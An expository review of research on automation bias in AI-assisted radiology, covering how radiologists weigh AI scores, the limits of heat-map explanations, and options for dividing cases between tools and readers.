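### Readers who follow wrong suggestions

Researchers who study automation bias usually give image readers a wrong suggestion on purpose and count how many follow it. In the best-known example, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

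| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which considers the experiment well controlled but warns against applying its numbers to practice, because the tool was simulated and wrong unusually often. The drop also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists did without any suggestion. Correct suggestions probably raised the first column, so part of the difference between the columns comes from the benefit of correct suggestions.

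*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with an AI tool and once without. In the cases where the tool raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were small, but the change among the least experienced readers is too large to dismiss.

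A tool that misses a disease can be as misleading as one that raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the tool wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these cancers. The suggestion seems to have changed what they saw as well as how they weighed it, so an equation that treats the reader's own evidence as fixed can't describe this effect.

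Radiologists sometimes have good reason to change an assessment after seeing a score. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said that the tool had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the tool. Finding a lesion on a second look gives a resident new evidence from the image, but becoming more confident without finding anything new may mean counting the same evidence twice.

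### Five years of pulmonary embolism flags

Experiments can't show what happens when radiologists use a tool every day for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a commercial tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large academic health system introduced it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The study covered 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists, and about half of the scans were from before the tool arrived.

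Radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. This gap could arise even if the tool had no influence on them, so it doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot, and the tool detects 88% of the clots and wrongly flags 2% of the other scans. Because most patients have no clot, most negative results would be correct, and a radiologist who never looked at the tool and was always right would agree with 83% of its positive results and 99% of its negative ones.

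Radiologists rejected about 30% of the flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. We can't tell which from the data, because the study has no independent diagnosis to show which flags were correct.

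A third possibility is that the tool or the mix of scans changed, so fewer flags were wrong. The tool flagged about 11% of scans. If radiologists had merely begun to accept flags they would have rejected earlier, the share of scans with a diagnosed embolism should have risen by about two percentage points. The researchers saw no discernible change in that share, although it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month.

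Follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right either. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. In about 26 of them, the radiologist had rejected the tool's flag on the first scan. On the later scan, both found an embolism in 31% of this group and both found none in 65%. The group is small, and a clot can form or clear between scans. Even when both had found an embolism on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of the patients who returned.

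The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the tool to estimate its effect on radiologists' accuracy and on patients. So far, the study shows that radiologists did not uniformly follow or ignore the flags, and that a survey of their behaviour in the first year would have been misleading about the third.

### How neglect and bias can both be true

Five radiology societies name both automation bias and its opposite, the unjustified rejection of an algorithm's advice, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The experiments seem to give conflicting results about which is more common, mainly because they measure different things.

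*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the tool's wrong suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the weight radiologists give the score with the weight they give their own reading. The same person can show automation bias on the first measure while neglecting the score on the second. For example, a radiologist who is undecided at 45% might get a wrong but strongly positive score, with a likelihood ratio of 20. With the estimated weights of 0.26 for the score and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading, the radiologist moves to about 65% and gives the wrong answer. This is bias by the first measure, even though the radiologist gave the score only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence.

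Studying only a tool's wrong suggestions makes any use of the tool look bad. A radiologist who weighs a good tool perfectly will sometimes make an error by following it, but will avoid more errors on other patients. An experiment can show whether radiologists rely on a tool too much only if it includes cases where the tool was right and readings done without the tool.

The same response to a score can give one tool too much weight and another too little, depending on how much each overlaps with what the radiologist already knows. Suppose a radiologist used the three invented hip fracture tools as the participants used CheXpert's scores. For a patient who had recently fallen, a flag from any of them would raise the radiologist's estimate of the probability of a fracture from 13% to about 23%. That is too high for the tool that copies the fall (the correct figure is 13%), about right for the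 one that partly overlaps with it (22%) and much too low for the independent one (44%). General advice to trust tools more, or less, can therefore make estimates worse.

The experiments also differed in ways that probably affected how much readers trusted the tool. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions and presented them as finished ratings that a reader could adopt. CheXpert gave probabilities, so a radiologist had to decide what to do with a figure such as 35%. Experience may matter too. The least experienced readers followed wrong suggestions most often in both the mammography and aneurysm experiments. No study has varied all these conditions together, so their relative importance is unknown.

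### Differences between radiologists

If a hospital could predict which radiologists benefit from a score, it could show the score only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictors in the data from the chest X-ray experiment, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the study found that neither experience nor accuracy without the tool reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

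Across the experiment, 48% of radiologists did better on average with the score. Chance alone would have produced a figure near 50% if the score had made no difference to anyone, so this result doesn't show that half of them are good at using it. The estimated weights b and d still varied between radiologists after a correction for chance, so radiologists do appear to use scores differently, but a hospital can't tell from a radiologist's seniority how they will use one.

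Radiologists also continued to differ in practice. In the fifth year after the embolism tool arrived, some still rejected about half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all. Experience made no clear difference here either. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but this was one of many comparisons and the difference was barely statistically significant.

A manager can also learn little about how a radiologist works from the rate of agreement alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was about 81% both among those who inspected 8% of the alerts and among those who inspected 45%. The researchers suggest that those who inspected few alerts mostly bypassed the tool, while those who inspected many examined its evidence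 critically.

### Whether training could help

In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested several ways to reduce automation bias. Tools could show the probability of each output, users could learn how the system reasons, and hospitals could make sure radiologists feel accountable for their decisions.

The chest X-ray experiment included something like the first and third of these. Participants saw probabilities, and some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to their accuracy or to the effect of the score. Participants also watched a video, read about the model's performance and looked at 50 example X-rays with its scores, but they still double counted. Only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought the tool was inaccurate, so distrust alone is unlikely to explain the low weight they gave it.

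Agarwal and colleagues leave training to reduce double counting to future work. Such training would have to differ from the fifty examples of the tool's output that their participants received, which can show what its scores look like but not which mistakes it shares with the reader. To learn that, radiologists would need to commit to their own probability before seeing the score and later learn the diagnosis, for enough patients to notice when their agreement with the tool had meant little.

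## Whether explanations reveal what the score relies on

Learning from confirmed cases takes time, so developers often show the radiologist an explanation next to the score. In medical imaging this is usually a heat map, which colours the regions of the X-ray that most influenced the score. Heat maps can't reliably show when a score came from the patient's age or the scanner, so the radiologist can't depend on them to decide when to discount it. In an experiment with deliberately biased models, heat maps gave clinicians no significant protection against the bias.

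### How software makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common method. It uses a late stage of the image network, where the network has reduced the X-ray to a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records where one visual pattern appears and how strongly. In the New York hip study by Badgeley and colleagues, for example, the network produced 2,048 grids of 8 × 8 cells.

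For each grid, the software calculates how much the score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger. This gives the pattern a weight. The software multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together, cell by cell:

heat at a cell = w₁ × (strength of pattern 1 there) + w₂ × (strength of pattern 2 there) + …

It then sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, often from blue for low values to red for high ones.

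The addition discards how much each pattern contributed, which the radiologist needs to know. Suppose one pattern responds to a fracture and another to thin bone, and both have a weight of 1. In one patient, the cell over the femoral neck has a strength of 4 for the fracture pattern and 0 for the thin-bone pattern. In another patient, these strengths are reversed. Both maps show a 4 in that cell, so the radiologist sees the same red spot, although only the first score is based on a fracture.

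Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that a heat map shows which part of an image the model used but not what it used there. Clinicians tend to assume that it was the sign they would have looked for themselves.

Traces of the scanner are even harder to see, because they can be spread over the whole image. Suppose such a trace adds 1 to each of the 64 cells, and a suspicious line in the bone adds 10 to a single cell. The New York network averaged each grid before the final step, so every cell in such a model counts equally towards the score. The scanner then contributes 64 of the 74 points, but the map shows one bright cell over the hip on an even, dull background.

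Each cell's value also depends on parts of the X-ray outside its own square, so a bright cell over the hip can reflect something elsewhere in the image. Because the software sets negative totals to zero, the map leaves out anything that lowers the score, such as a scanner trace that makes clinic patients score lower.

Heat maps work better for shortcuts that sit in one place, such as a metal marker near the edge of the film. A bright spot on the marker is a good reason to investigate the model, but finding one on the hip instead is poor evidence that the model has no shortcut.

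### A hip tool with convincing maps

Sato, Takegami and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, used Grad-CAM heat maps to check a hip fracture tool. They split 5,242 pelvic X-rays of patients with a broken hip, from three Japanese hospitals, into a half with the fracture and a half without. The tool reached an AUC of 0.99. In all 20 fracture images they examined, the brightest region of the map matched the fracture, and they describe the maps as showing the correct diagnostic basis.

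The 20 images all came from those the tool had classified correctly, so they can't show what happens when it makes an error. The dataset's design is much better evidence. Both halves of each X-ray come from the same patient, scanner and order, so neither age nor order priority can distinguish them. As with a matched test set, the AUC of 0.99 must come from something that differs between the two sides of the pelvis.

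The score may not always rely on the fracture. In 452 of the X-rays, the other hip contained an implant, so a model could have learned to treat metal as a sign of no fracture. The dataset also included no patients with two healthy hips, and the tool's false-alarm rate among such patients is unknown.

In a reading test, 31 residents' accuracy rose from 84.7% to 91.2% when they saw the tool's output with the maps. No group saw the output without the maps, so it is unclear whether the maps contributed to the improvement.

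### Biased scores with and without heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the missing comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous failure of breathing. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

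The first two cases had no score. The next six came with a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, from a standard model in three cases and a biased model in the other three. The last came with advice from an invented colleague. The trial record, as reproduced by Syfrah, describes three biases, and each participant met only one of them:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
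- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Along with the scores, 226 randomly chosen participants saw a Grad-CAM map whenever a score was above 50. The other 231 saw only the scores.

These biases are extreme versions of the overlap problem. A pneumonia score that is high for everyone over 80 gives no new information to a clinician who knows the patient's age. The filter is similar to a process variable such as the scanner, because it changes the image but is not a sign of disease.

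The maps gave clear hints about what the biased models relied on. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the patient did not have pneumonia, and the map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where the age-driven model had picked up bone density. Co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios, in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), that the model biased by body mass index highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice.

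Without any score, participants were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Score | Heat map | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps reduced the loss from the biased scores by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This reduction was not significant, although the interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss. According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity. Participants diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have, as one would expect when a model is always biased in the same direction.

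To use the map, a participant had to notice that the bright areas were bones, work out that bone density reflects age, and realise that they had already taken the patient's age into account. That is hard to do while diagnosing a breathless patient. The experiment can't show where participants went wrong, or whether they counted age twice or trusted the tool more than their own judgement.

None of this tested radiologists, who may be better at reading such maps, and people may respond differently in a web survey than on a hospital ward. But in one respect the participants had an easier task than a radiologist with a hip X-ray. Pneumonia is in the lungs, so a map that highlights bone looks wrong. If a hip fracture tool responds to thin bone, its map looks plausible because it highlights the place where a fracture would be.

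A follow-up experiment found the same kind of harm from wrong scores. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports how 259 clinicians in nine states chose treatments for similar patients. On the diagnoses the model mostly got wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without the model and 50% with it. This experiment did not include heat maps, so the evidence that heat maps give little protection still comes largely from the 2023 study.

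### Explanations that increase trust

An explanation can also change how readily people accept a score, whether or not they understand its basis. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) examined this with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from an invented tool, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the advice (a local explanation), while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison (a global explanation).

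When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with the box and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, they were right in 23.6% of cases with the box and 26.1% with the comparison image, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also followed the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong, a tendency the researchers call simple trust.

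An explanation that revealed the basis of the advice should have helped physicians reject the wrong suggestions. The boxes apparently just made them agree with the advice more often. More agreement can still be worthwhile when the tool is usually right. With three of every four suggestions correct, as in the experiment, average accuracy works out to 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with comparison images. But no group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than no explanation.

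When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only if the tool's stated confidence was low, and the other physicians only if it was high. Radiologists on the research team had made all the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to a plausible explanation, not whether a real tool's map shows what the model relied on.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy, but found no clear evidence that it changed how useful they thought the advice was. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) includes a survey in which 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM maps easy to understand and trustworthy, but they could think so even if the maps didn't help them at all.

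The same review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without assistance, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in that order, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

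Written explanations have the same weakness, although they may look more like reasons. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which physicians made better radiology diagnoses when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step than when they had no help. However, GPT-4's step-by-step answers were correct more often than its standard answers (80% versus 75%), so physicians may have benefited partly from better advice. A fluent explanation also doesn't prove that the model used the image. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, leading models described details of X-rays and other images that they had never received.

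### More direct ways to show the basis

The split score that Badgeley and colleagues suggested would show the contributions of the image and the recorded data separately. The split is fairly easy for their own joint model, a logistic regression, because each input adds a separate amount to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by a separate factor.

Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture. For one patient, the model multiplies the odds by 5 for her age and fall, by 2 for the urgent order and the emergency scanner, and by 3 for the image. The odds rise from 3:97 to 90:97, a probability of 48%. A radiologist who sees only the 48% can't separate the three factors. If the tool also shows the factors, a radiologist who has already allowed for the age and the fall can leave out the 5. The factor for the image is then roughly a likelihood ratio conditional on the recorded facts.

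Even after the split, the image factor can reflect age, especially if the developers record age only as above or below the median. When thin bone and old age nearly always occur together, two models can make the same predictions while giving bone and age different weights. The image factor also overlaps with the radiologist's own reading, because the model doesn't take that reading as an input. A split score can therefore help radiologists avoid double counting the history more easily than double counting the film.

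Badgeley and colleagues cite as a precedent a system that uses health records to calculate how much of a patient's risk is due to age, gender and earlier hospital stays. They did not show any radiologists a score split this way, and there seems to be no published trial of one for hip fractures.

Another approach is to change one feature of the image and run the tool again. A second model generates a realistic copy of the X-ray, called a counterfactual image, in which, for example, the bones look younger but the suspicious line is still there. Suppose the original scores 90%, the copy with younger-looking bones scores 55%, and a copy with the line removed scores 85%. The score evidently depends much more on how the bones look than on the line.

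Unlike a heat map, this method can reveal influences spread over the whole image, but only if the generator changes only what it should. That is hard to guarantee. A generator trained on X-rays in which most fracture images came from one scanner may add that scanner's grain whenever it adds a fracture. The method is also better suited to auditing a tool than to use during a busy shift, since someone has to check each copy.

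Evidence from users is limited. In the strongest study of counterfactual images in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to these images or one of two other kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

The simplest alternative is a sentence next to the score, based on the hospital's own tests. For the 84-year-old woman it might read: "In patients over 80 without a fracture, this tool raises a false alarm in 35%, compared with its published rate of 12%." The radiologist can then see that a flag is weaker evidence of a fracture in a patient of that age, without interpreting colours or knowing anything about neural networks. In the experiment with biased models, the equivalent would have been a warning that the pneumonia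 score is high for everyone aged 80 or over.

A sentence about overlap would probably work better than a highlighted rib cage, but nobody appears to have tested one with radiologists, and two experiments give reason for caution. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly told radiologists which inputs the model used, yet the radiologists still treated the score as independent of their own reading. In the follow-up by Jabbour and colleagues, some participants saw the message that the model "defers to you" in place of its doubtful scores. They had to confirm beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease, but they still left more patients untreated than they did without the model. People can evidently read and accept a statement without using it correctly, so a sentence about overlap should include the number to apply.

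A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco, may provide some relevant evidence. It will compare ways of presenting a model's output to clinicians, including as a running update of the patient's probability and with a measure of uncertainty. A running update shows clinicians how much to revise their estimate, but the revision will be too large if the calculation doesn't account for information they have already considered.

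### Whether a radiologist needs an explanation at all

Some philosophers and doctors think the search for explanations is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. Trials had shown that the drugs helped, whereas plausible medical theories have often been wrong. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful evidence that a tool is accurate in its intended use, and should not give up accuracy for a model that people can follow.

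Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make the related argument that a doctor may believe an opaque tool's output if the process behind it is reliable, which people can establish through testing, past performance and expert knowledge. They add that a reliable output doesn't by itself settle what the doctor should do.

Ghassemi and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They favour thorough validation over explanations because current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual prediction. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) similarly gives clinicians seven questions to ask about a tool, none of which is about how the model works. They include whether the developers studied similar patients, how they defined the labels and who is accountable when the tool fails.

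The opposing view is that a radiologist can't properly use evidence whose basis is hidden. One reason is the overlap problem. Another is that a radiologist who disagrees with a bare score of 90% has no stated reason to dispute. A colleague who suspects a fracture, by contrast, can point to a line in the bone, and the radiologist can reply that it is a blood vessel.

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and the assessment of bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. In two of the departments, the radiologists ended up disregarding the results in their decisions. Only those in the third regularly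 took them into account, after working to relate the tool's results to their own reasoning.

Both sides can find support in this study. Opacity got in the way in all three departments, but the radiologists in one of them found a way to work with a tool that remained opaque. The study was observational and did not measure whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

The comparison with drugs helps with the overlap problem if it is about ingredients. Suppose a patient who already takes paracetamol for pain asks for a cold remedy. Even if trials have shown that each product works on its own, the pharmacist has to know whether the remedy contains paracetamol, and how much, because the patient could end up with a double dose. The pharmacist doesn't need to know how paracetamol relieves pain to give this advice.

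A radiologist is in the same position with a score. The three hypothetical hip fracture tools had identical published accuracy, but a flag from each deserved a different weight in a patient who had fallen. Accuracy measured on the tool alone is therefore not enough for a tool that advises. London's argument still holds if the hospital tests what the tool adds to the patient's history and the radiologist's reading, which is closer to a drug trial that adds a treatment to usual care.

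The opposing view is also overstated. If a hospital has measured a flag's conditional likelihood ratio, the radiologist knows how much weight to give the flag without knowing how the model works.

However, a measured weight is an average over similar patients at one hospital. It is a poor guide for a patient with Paget's disease or an old implant if the hospital had few such cases, and it can become wrong when the scanners change. If the hospital knows which variables the score depends on, it at least knows which changes to watch for. For the individual patient, a local explanation such as a box or a bright spot only shows the radiologist where to look again. If the radiologist finds nothing there, the explanation is no reason to give the score more weight.

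## When to look at the score, and what to do when it disagrees

The timing of the score matters because a radiologist can take a second look at the film only after a first. A hospital can show the score while the radiologist reads the film or after they have recorded an opinion. It can also use the score only to sort cases, or let the tool decide some cases alone.

### The score on screen during the reading

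Seeing the score from the start could help a radiologist search the image, as reading the clinical history before the X-ray can. It can also mislead the search. In the eye-tracking study of mammography, readers spent less time looking at cancers that the tool had wrongly cleared.

Most radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the score this way, and on average it slowed their readings slightly without making them more accurate.

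The main drawback of seeing the score first is that the radiologist never forms an opinion without it. A radiologist who sees "90%" and then estimates a 40% chance of a fracture can't say how much of that estimate came from the film. If the hospital later finds that the score mostly reflects the patient's age, the radiologist has no separate reading to go back to.

### The score after a recorded first reading

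Alternatively, the radiologist can read the request form and the film, write down a probability, and only then open the score. Some products already work roughly this way. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) reports that ClearRead Xray gives its advice after the radiologist's initial interpretation and that hundreds of institutions in 13 countries use it.

Recording a first opinion doesn't prevent double counting. Of the 68 radiologists whose combined readings showed double counting in the chest X-ray experiment, 35 had always given their own probability first. But these 35 read all 50 patients before seeing any scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the score appears seconds after the radiologist's own answer.

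The recorded reading gives the radiologist a fixed number to discount and gives a hospital the data it needs to estimate that discount.

Looking at the score takes time, and most of that time goes on disagreements. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve a decision only by contradicting it, and that experts take a long time to resolve contradictions. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 300 have a fracture. If the radiologist misses 15 of these fractures, a tool that flags 60% of fractures and 12% of intact hips, independently of the radiologist, would flag nine of the missed fractures and 1,164 intact hips. At two minutes for each second look, the department would spend about 39 hours to find at most nine fractures, and fewer if the tool tends to miss the same ones as the radiologist.

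Wolczynski and colleagues therefore propose tools that give advice only when the expected benefit is worth the expert's time. In their tests, which partly simulated how people respond to advice, these tools added more value than tools trained only for accuracy. They also argue that a less accurate tool can be more helpful if it does well on the cases the expert tends to get wrong. Alex Moehring, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, made a related suggestion to MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. He said developers could reduce the overlap by training tools to concentrate on information that the human isn't already using.

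When a tool gives advice on only some cases, radiologists may mistake a lack of advice for a negative result. Clinicians may have done this in the follow-up experiment by Jabbour and colleagues when the model "deferred" to them.

### The score used only to sort the cases

A hospital can also hide the score from the radiologist and use it only to set the reading order. Suppose 100 hip X-rays are waiting, ten of them show a fracture, and each takes three minutes to read. The tool flags nine of the ten fractures and nine of the other 90 X-rays, and the software moves these 18 to the front. A flagged fracture then waits about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 149 minutes in random order. The fracture that the tool missed waits about 176 minutes on average.

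Sorting films by score delays the reading of a fracture the algorithm missed, but the radiologist can still find it because they read every film. Sorting also reduces double counting, though some remains if the radiologist knows how the list works. They can infer that a film at the top had a high score, and they may search the films at the bottom less carefully.

Amin and colleagues found that, at intermediate levels of overlap, withholding a weak tool's score can be better than showing it, so sorting cases by the score seems a natural use for such a tool. But if the score mostly reflects the order priority, the hospital gains nothing by sorting on it, because it could sort on the priority directly.

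### Dividing the cases

The remaining option is to let the tool decide some cases and give the rest to a radiologist. One argument for this comes from a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which human–AI pairs were on average less accurate than the better partner alone. *RareLens* (2026), a study of a language model for diagnosing rare diseases, cites this meta-analysis and reports a similar result. Physicians improved substantially with the model's help but still did worse than the model alone.

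Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide chest X-rays among the tool alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the score. They compared the errors of these three options at each level of the score, counting a false alarm as half as bad as a miss and adding $10 per patient for a radiologist's time.

For clouded areas in the lung, the tool would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. If a miss cost enough, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the score. The division of cases between the tool and radiologists that produced the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

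Few cases go to a radiologist along with the score, for two reasons. Seeing a score close to zero made radiologists more accurate, but the tool alone was even more accurate and cost nothing. When the score was in the middle of the range, radiologists did better than the tool, but they did best without seeing the score.

The result changes if radiologists combine the evidence correctly. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the tool would still decide 21% of cases, because a radiologist with the score would make the same decision. The other 79% would go to a radiologist who sees the score. The argument for keeping radiologists and the tool apart therefore depends on how radiologists use scores now, and it would largely disappear if training stopped them from double counting.

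This division has been calculated but not tested. The radiologists in the experiment did not know that the cases might be sorted by score, and they may read differently if they know that the easy ones have been removed. The calculation also treats one finding at a time. On a real chest X-ray, the score may be clear for the lungs but uncertain for the heart, so a radiologist has to read the X-ray anyway.

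### Later tests of the same idea

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division with people, though the participants were not experts and the task was fact-checking. They measured how often people judged a statement correctly at each level of the AI's stated confidence. They used this to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested all five. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

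The best arrangement had the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability from them made no detectable difference. This agrees with the chest X-ray calculation that a score adds little once the tool has handled its high-confidence cases.

When the fact-checkers had to decide every case, however, they did significantly better with the AI's probability than without it. A simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. Many hospitals also need a person to decide every case, because they can't let a tool report alone, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gained nothing on average from the score. They gave it too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers gave the AI's probability about the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much.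 An AI fact-checker may also overlap less with what a layperson knows than an X-ray model does with what a radiologist sees.

The best division of work between people and AI changes as tools improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that if the newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, people would still receive a substantial share of the statements, but people and AI together would be hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

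In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) reused the chest X-ray data to train a model that chooses, for each film, between the tool, an unassisted radiologist and a radiologist with the score. The model could use the image as well as the score, and they excluded all readings that included the clinical history. The table shows its choices for 65 test films. At a cost of 0.02, involving a radiologist is worthwhile only if it brings the stated probability at least two percentage points closer to the specialists' standard.

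| Cost of a radiologist | Finding | Tool alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clouded area in the lung | 4 | 39 | 22 |
| 0 | Heart or centre of the chest | 14 | 4 | 47 |
| 0.02 | Clouded area in the lung | 30 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.02 | Heart or centre of the chest | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Clouded area in the lung | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Heart or centre of the chest | 65 | 0 | 0 |

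The choices for the lung match the earlier calculation, since most films that go to a radiologist go without the score. This division helped, with an average deviation from the standard of 0.205, compared with 0.303 for the tool alone and 0.229 for radiologists who always saw the score. The choices for the heart at zero cost seem to contradict the calculation, because 47 of the 65 films go to a radiologist with the score, but this division brought no benefit. The average deviation was 0.232, the same as for the tool alone.

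These differences are uncertain because there were only 65 test films, but they suggest that a hospital should work out the division separately for each finding. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun et al., 2026) also found large differences between findings in the same data. Both the tool and the radiologists who saw its output had their largest advantages over unassisted radiologists on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures. However, some of these differences may come from the readers, because different combinations of radiologists read different films.

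### Separate roles, and the case against them

Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have turned this idea into a proposal for hospitals. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) summarises their editorial, which argues that radiologists don't know when to trust a tool and when to trust themselves. They suggest giving each a clearly defined role, in one of three ways:

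- Software first collects the patient's background from the health record, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist makes the diagnosis first, and software then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- Software handles routine cases alone, and radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones.

A hospital could mix these approaches, for example by letting software review X-rays overnight in a trauma centre and having radiologists lead during daytime teaching. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to measure how each approach affects accuracy, efficiency and clinician satisfaction.

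The first two arrangements avoid much of the overlap problem because they don't give the radiologist a second opinion on the film. If a summary states that the patient fell on Tuesday, the radiologist can count that fact once. If it adds that the patient is at "high risk of fracture", it becomes a score again. *RareLens* cites earlier studies in which collaboration worked especially well when the model gathered and organised the information before the clinician reviewed it.

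Letting software handle cases alone is more controversial. An image-only tool can't use the clinical history, which made the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment more accurate. The hospital can reduce this problem by using the history as well as the score to decide which cases a radiologist reads, so that every patient who has fallen and can't stand is included.

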